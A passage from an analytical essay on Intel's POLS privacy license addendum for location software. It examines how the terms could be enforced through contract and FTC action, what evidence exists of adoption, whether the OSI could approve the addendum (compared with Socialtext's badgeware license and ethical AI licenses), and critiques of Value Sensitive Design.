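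No party may bring an action under the agreement more than a year after the claim arose, whereas New York normally allows six years for a contract claim. A user might learn of a secret sale only after the year had passed, and the license has no exception for late discovery. The user could argue that the limit applies only to a "party", which an end user is not. The developer would answer that someone who relies on a contract must also accept its limits. Courts often take that view of third-party beneficiaries, so a prudent user would sue within the year.

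Each party also waives the right to a jury, and the same argument about the word "party" applies. Losing a jury would not defeat the claim, but it might reduce the pressure on a developer to settle.

Even without these terms, the user would have to show harm. Baker Botts expects this to be difficult for the Conservancy, which is pursuing open-source principles rather than money, but notes that the court could order Vizio to hand over the code. A user whose history helped a stalker could show serious injury. But most users would know only that a broker had their data, and a lawsuit would cost them far more than any likely award. An order to stop and to delete the data would be a more realistic aim for them than damages.

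### Action by a consumer protection agency

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices under federal law. Under the addendum, a developer agrees that a breach "may" be such a practice, but that agreement does not bind the agency or a court. The compulsory warning is likely to be more useful as evidence. If a company tells users it needs their informed consent and then sells their histories without asking, it has made a false statement to the public about something that matters to them.

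The conflict between the warning and the refusal principle would help users in a deception case, because the FTC could hold the developer to what it told them, even if the developer could argue in a contract case that it had to offer only a chance to refuse. A developer who left out the warning would breach the license, but the FTC would then lack this evidence and have to rely on other statements, misleading omissions or unfairness. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

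The FTC's recent location-data cases make such an action plausible. Its January 2024 complaint against InMarket Media resembles the friend-finder example. InMarket collected locations through its own shopping apps. The FTC alleged that the company told users about the apps' features but did not disclose that it would also use the data for targeted advertising. The FTC also alleged that keeping the data for five years was unfair, a concern similar to the one behind the addendum's deletion principle. The settlement barred InMarket from selling or licensing precise location data. The same month, the FTC settled with the data broker X-Mode Social over sales of raw location data that could reveal visits to places such as medical clinics.

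Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. Kochava, another broker, fought the FTC in federal court in Idaho. The judge dismissed the agency's first complaint in 2023 because it had not alleged enough likely harm to consumers, but allowed an amended version to proceed in February 2024. The 2024 ruling established only that the FTC's theory could support a case if the agency proved its facts.

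Friend-finder users could not make the FTC take up their complaint, and the agency might never notice a small developer. State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and some state laws, including New York's, also let consumers themselves sue over deceptive practices. Unlike claims under the POLS license, consumer protection claims can also be brought against the broker that bought the histories, as the actions against X-Mode and Kochava show.

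## What happened after the release, and did the method succeed inside a company?

When Friedman and colleagues wrote their paper in 2006, "early university adopters" at several institutions were using POLS. Friedman and colleagues do not name the institutions or describe what anyone had built. This early use may never have put the privacy terms into practice, because researchers trying out a prototype among themselves may have had no outside end users to inform.

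Intel kept developing the program that year. Version 1.1 supported eight phone models from HTC and Motorola, which various companies resold as about 30 phones. Intel lists Wi-Fi support for two of them. Intel also offered its map of cell towers around Seattle under the same privacy license, so the terms covered data as well as code. The documentation for version 1.1 dates from 20 September 2006, and SourceForge (2006) still offers that version as the latest.

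There is little evidence of later use. SourceForge's download page shows no weekly downloads, and Open Hub, a directory where people can declare which open-source programs they use, shows no users of POLS. These figures are weak evidence that POLS went unused, because few people declare their software on such sites and nobody today needs a positioning program for phones from 2006. Friedman and her co-authors give no download figure for POLS to compare with Place Lab's.

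The copy of the license on Intel's project site still has only the placeholder "URL TBD" for the address of the planned best-practices website, so a developer could not have found the website from there.

### The announcement of November 2006

Ten months after the release, John Miller, a privacy and security policy manager at Intel, sent an announcement to David Farber, who ran a mailing list called Interesting People, and asked the list's readers for comments. Farber posted it on 9 November, and Maher forwarded it to the ICANN task force two days later. SecLists' *Interesting People* (2006) archive holds 137 messages from that month, with no reply under Intel's subject line. Readers may have answered privately, since Miller had asked Farber to pass on any comments he did not publish.

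The release got some coverage in the trade press. In *Intel Drafts Privacy License for Mobile Device Software*, Zimmer quoted a Computerworld story and praised Intel for working with privacy scholars, but he expected enforcement to be the challenge. In a fuller copy of the story, *Intel drafts privacy license for mobile device software* (2006), Todd Kort, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that nearly 90% of the phones from two large US operators could already be located, but that most customers either did not know this or had chosen not to use it. He thought privacy protection would not drive sales. If he was right, developers had little commercial reason to accept the addendum's duties.

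Intel's announcement also overstated what the addendum required. It said developers would have to disclose how long they kept information, and the news story repeated this, but the notice principle in the license does not require it.

POLS may have failed to spread because phone makers soon began supplying positioning themselves, rather than because of its privacy terms. In July 2008 Apple opened the iPhone to outside developers and gave them a built-in location service, which asked for the user's permission before an application received any coordinates. Developers on that system did not need POLS or its license.

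### Could the addendum have become an approved open-source term?

Most open-source licenses forbid changes to their wording, so a developer cannot simply add privacy terms. Intel could write a separate license for its own program, but it wanted others to be able to attach the addendum to licenses they already used. It therefore asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to approve the addendum as an optional attachment that would not affect a license's existing certification.

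The OSI tests licenses against the ten rules of its Open Source Definition. Two of them raise the most serious questions about the addendum.

Rule 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor. The OSI's examples are bans on using a program in a business or for genetic research. The addendum bans no field by name, and an advertiser, an employer or a police force could use POLS if it told people what it was doing. But the duty to give notice has no exceptions, so the police could not use a POLS product to follow a suspect secretly. An opponent could argue that this excludes covert investigation as a field. Intel could have answered that the addendum governs how developers treat end users, whatever their business. This answer fits the wording of the rule better, though an OSI reviewer could reasonably have disagreed.

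The addendum is harder to reconcile with rule 10, on technology neutrality, under which no term "may be predicated on any individual technology or style of interface". The addendum requires every product to display a set text at installation and at intervals afterwards, which a tracking device without a screen cannot do. The text also refers to "your mobile device", which would make no sense on a desktop computer. The limitation to location data is less of a problem, because many technologies can produce such data.

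Intel could have fixed this with a short exception for products that have no display. Compulsory notices also had a precedent. Corbet (2007) points out in *Open-source badgeware* that version 2 of the GPL already requires some interactive programs to show a copyright and warranty notice when they start.

### The Socialtext case

On 13 November 2006, four days after Farber posted Intel's announcement, the software company Socialtext made a very similar request. Socialtext sold wikis, websites that their readers can edit, to businesses. It asked the OSI to approve an addendum to existing licenses that would require anyone who reused its code to display its name, logo and web address. Critics called such terms "badgeware".

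The request ran into a procedural problem that also applied to Intel's, because the OSI certifies complete licenses, not individual clauses. In *OSI, GAP, and "Exhibit B" licences*, Moen wrote that Socialtext was in effect asking the OSI to examine all 58 approved licenses, find those that allowed changes, and reapprove each with the clause attached. He also thought the clause broke the rule on technology neutrality, because it seemed to rule out programs with no user interface.

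The OSI debated attribution for months. According to its board minutes of 13 December 2006, the directors discussed the issue at length without reaching a consensus. They worried that approval would cause "some headaches", but also that refusal would hurt companies doing good work at the margins of open source. The board held a call on 31 January 2007 (OSI) to settle which of the ten rules limited attribution terms, and its minutes of 7 February 2007 describe attribution as the main issue in license approval. Neither the December nor the February minutes mention Intel's request. The OSI's list of approved licenses does not include the addendum, and no decision on it is known.

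Socialtext gave up on the addendum and instead combined the Mozilla Public License, an approved license, with its attribution clause and a clause covering software used over a network. eWEEK reports that Ross Mayfield, the company's chief executive, accepted the objection about technology neutrality as valid. The final wording required the attribution only where a program had a graphical interface. The OSI's license committee could not agree on a recommendation, but its chairman personally favoured approval, and the board approved the complete license on 25 July 2007.

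Mayfield told The Register (*OSI approves 'badgeware' license*, 2007) that the process had taken more than nine months, left his company with legal fees and somewhat damaged its reputation. He was still glad of the result. In *OSI approves CPAL at OSCON 2007* (Mayfield, 2007), he thanked the OSI and said Socialtext could now call itself "genuinely Open Source".

Intel could have submitted the whole POLS license for approval, as Socialtext did with its own, with an exception for products without screens. But that would have produced only one more approved license, and Intel wanted an attachment that worked with many. Intel also had less support, because POLS was a single research program. About 40 companies already used attribution terms like Socialtext's, which gave the OSI a practical reason to settle that question.

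A good purpose might not have helped either. In July 2007 an OSI director moved that the board reaffirm its policy of judging licenses only by their compliance with the Open Source Definition (OSI). Under such a policy, the board would have had to treat a clause protecting battered spouses the same way as one requiring the display of a company's logo.

### Did open-source licenses come to embrace other values?

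Friedman and colleagues believed they had shown that open-source licenses "could embrace a range of other values". Hacktivismo, a group of hackers and human rights activists, had already tried this in 2002 with a license that forbade people from using its software to violate human rights and from adding features that spied on users. People also raised the idea on the OSI's discussion list, whose *January 2007 Archives by date* (2007) includes a thread titled "non-military use license" among the messages about Socialtext.

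Such licenses attracted more interest from 2019, when the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License, which ties the use of software to respect for human rights. A human rights lawyer later led the drafting of a third version for the Organization for Ethical Source, which Ehmke co-founded. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) thought the movement was gaining momentum but could not tell whether developers would adopt the licenses widely. It advised companies to give any software under them an extra internal review. Because checking the terms takes time, a license can lose even users who have no intention of breaking it.

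The largest test has come from artificial intelligence, where Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people copy and change a model but forbid listed uses, such as exploiting children, and require anyone who passes on a modified model to keep the restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) reports about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licenses by the end of 2023. Sonar's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use* warns that the OSI does not accept such restrictions as open source. The OSI's 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. The addendum is milder than a RAIL license because it regulates how developers treat end users and does not list forbidden purposes, but both depend on later developers passing the conditions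 on.

Jewitt and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licenses from AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face to the applications that developers built with them. In 35.5% of these steps, developers dropped restrictive terms and released their work under a permissive license. The figure covers restrictive terms in general, not RAIL conditions alone, and it does not show how many people then misused a model. But it does show that developers often fail to pass on required terms when nobody checks, even where the original license is public and easy to find. The addendum's second term, which requires developers to bind those who build on their work, would face the same problem.

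The researchers' claim therefore holds under their own definition of open source, which allows restrictions on use. It has largely failed under the OSI's definition because, although people have written many licenses around social values, the OSI has kept its rule against restricting fields of use.

### Did Value Sensitive Design succeed at Intel?

Friedman and colleagues wrote that the project "demonstrates the success of using Value Sensitive Design theory and methods" in industry, and called it one of the first such applications. Success here could mean either getting a company to write privacy terms and release software under them, or getting developers to treat end users better.

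The evidence for the first is good. Intel released a working program, POLS, under terms that its researchers had derived from a VSD analysis and that lawyers had turned into a contract. To do so, it had to keep useful outside code out of the program and go without the certified open-source license it said it would have preferred.

Even so, this was an easy setting for the method. POLS was a research program that Intel gave away, so most of the duties applied to other firms and did not reduce any Intel product's earnings. Two of VSD's founders, Friedman and Kahn, worked on the project, so it does not show whether a company's own staff could have done the same without them. The researchers also did not have to persuade a reluctant company from outside, since three of the five authors worked for Intel.

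There is almost no evidence for the second achievement. The conference's program committee met in early June 2006, so the researchers submitted their paper within a few months of the release, when they could hardly have known how developers would behave. They reported no application that displayed the required warning and no user who refused collection. To show an effect on conduct, someone would have to compare applications built on POLS with similar ones built on other software, and check what the developers of each told users and how long they kept users' data.

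Developers could also easily avoid the addendum's terms by not using the software it covered. When The Register asked Chris DiBona, who ran Google's open-source work, about the network clause in Socialtext's license, he said that Google had enough engineers to write its own code: "we can just not use it". The addendum has the same limit, because the firms with the most location data are among those best able to build a substitute.

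The later VSD literature has mostly used the case as an example of method. In 2017 Friedman, Hendry and Borning published a survey of 14 VSD methods, which Friedman and Hendry expanded into a chapter of their 2019 book. The addendum illustrates one of these methods, the co-evolution of technology and social structure, in which designers work on a system together with the laws or policies around it. The illustration needs only the terms and the reasoning behind them, so the continued citation of the case is not evidence that the terms worked.

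#### An objection from within design research

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009), in *Values as Lived Experience*, argued that VSD gives too much weight to values that designers identify in advance. They wanted researchers to begin with empirical work to discover which values matter to the people concerned. The addendum is open to this objection because its makers began with privacy and an existing model of informed consent rather than with interviews. Intel's earlier studies of location sharing only slightly weaken the objection.

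*Bringing Design to the Privacy Table* (Wong and Mulligan, 2019), co-written by one of the addendum's legal advisers, makes a related criticism. It objects to privacy engineering that treats privacy as already defined, often as control over personal data through notice and choice. Wong and Mulligan do not criticize VSD, and they recommend approaches that explore values as part of the remedy. But their criticism applies to the addendum, whose first two principles are notice and refusal, even though VSD was meant to avoid this problem.

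Wong and Mulligan give an example of a privacy assessment that missed what people minded. In 2008, US officials assessed the privacy risks of airport body scanners by asking whether passengers' data was under control. The scanners appeared acceptable because they blurred faces and deleted the images. But passengers objected to strangers looking at their naked bodies, and the government had to pay for an expensive redesign that showed only a generic outline.

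The teenager in the Reno study who worried about his parents had a similar complaint, since better notice would not have made refusing easier for him. Interviews with people in his position might have persuaded the addendum's makers to keep a rule on voluntariness.

#### A comparison with Microsoft

Another VSD project of the period did more to involve the people it affected. *Value Tensions in Design* (Miller, Friedman and colleagues, 2007) describes work on a system through which software engineers at Microsoft could share knowledge about code. Such a system can help colleagues, but it can also expose an engineer who asks a basic question. Before settling the design, the researchers surveyed employees about possible features and policies. They ruled out options that even a small group strongly opposed ("value dams") and favoured those that many people liked ("value flows"). They then studied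 how employees used the system.

The Microsoft project therefore offers better evidence that VSD can affect a product in use. It was also easier to study, because the users worked for one company and the researchers could reach them. POLS's eventual end users were harder to reach, because they would encounter the program only inside other firms' products. But Friedman and colleagues knew of early adopters among developers at several universities, and could have asked them which terms they had carried out, which they had found impractical, and whether they would have chosen POLS again.
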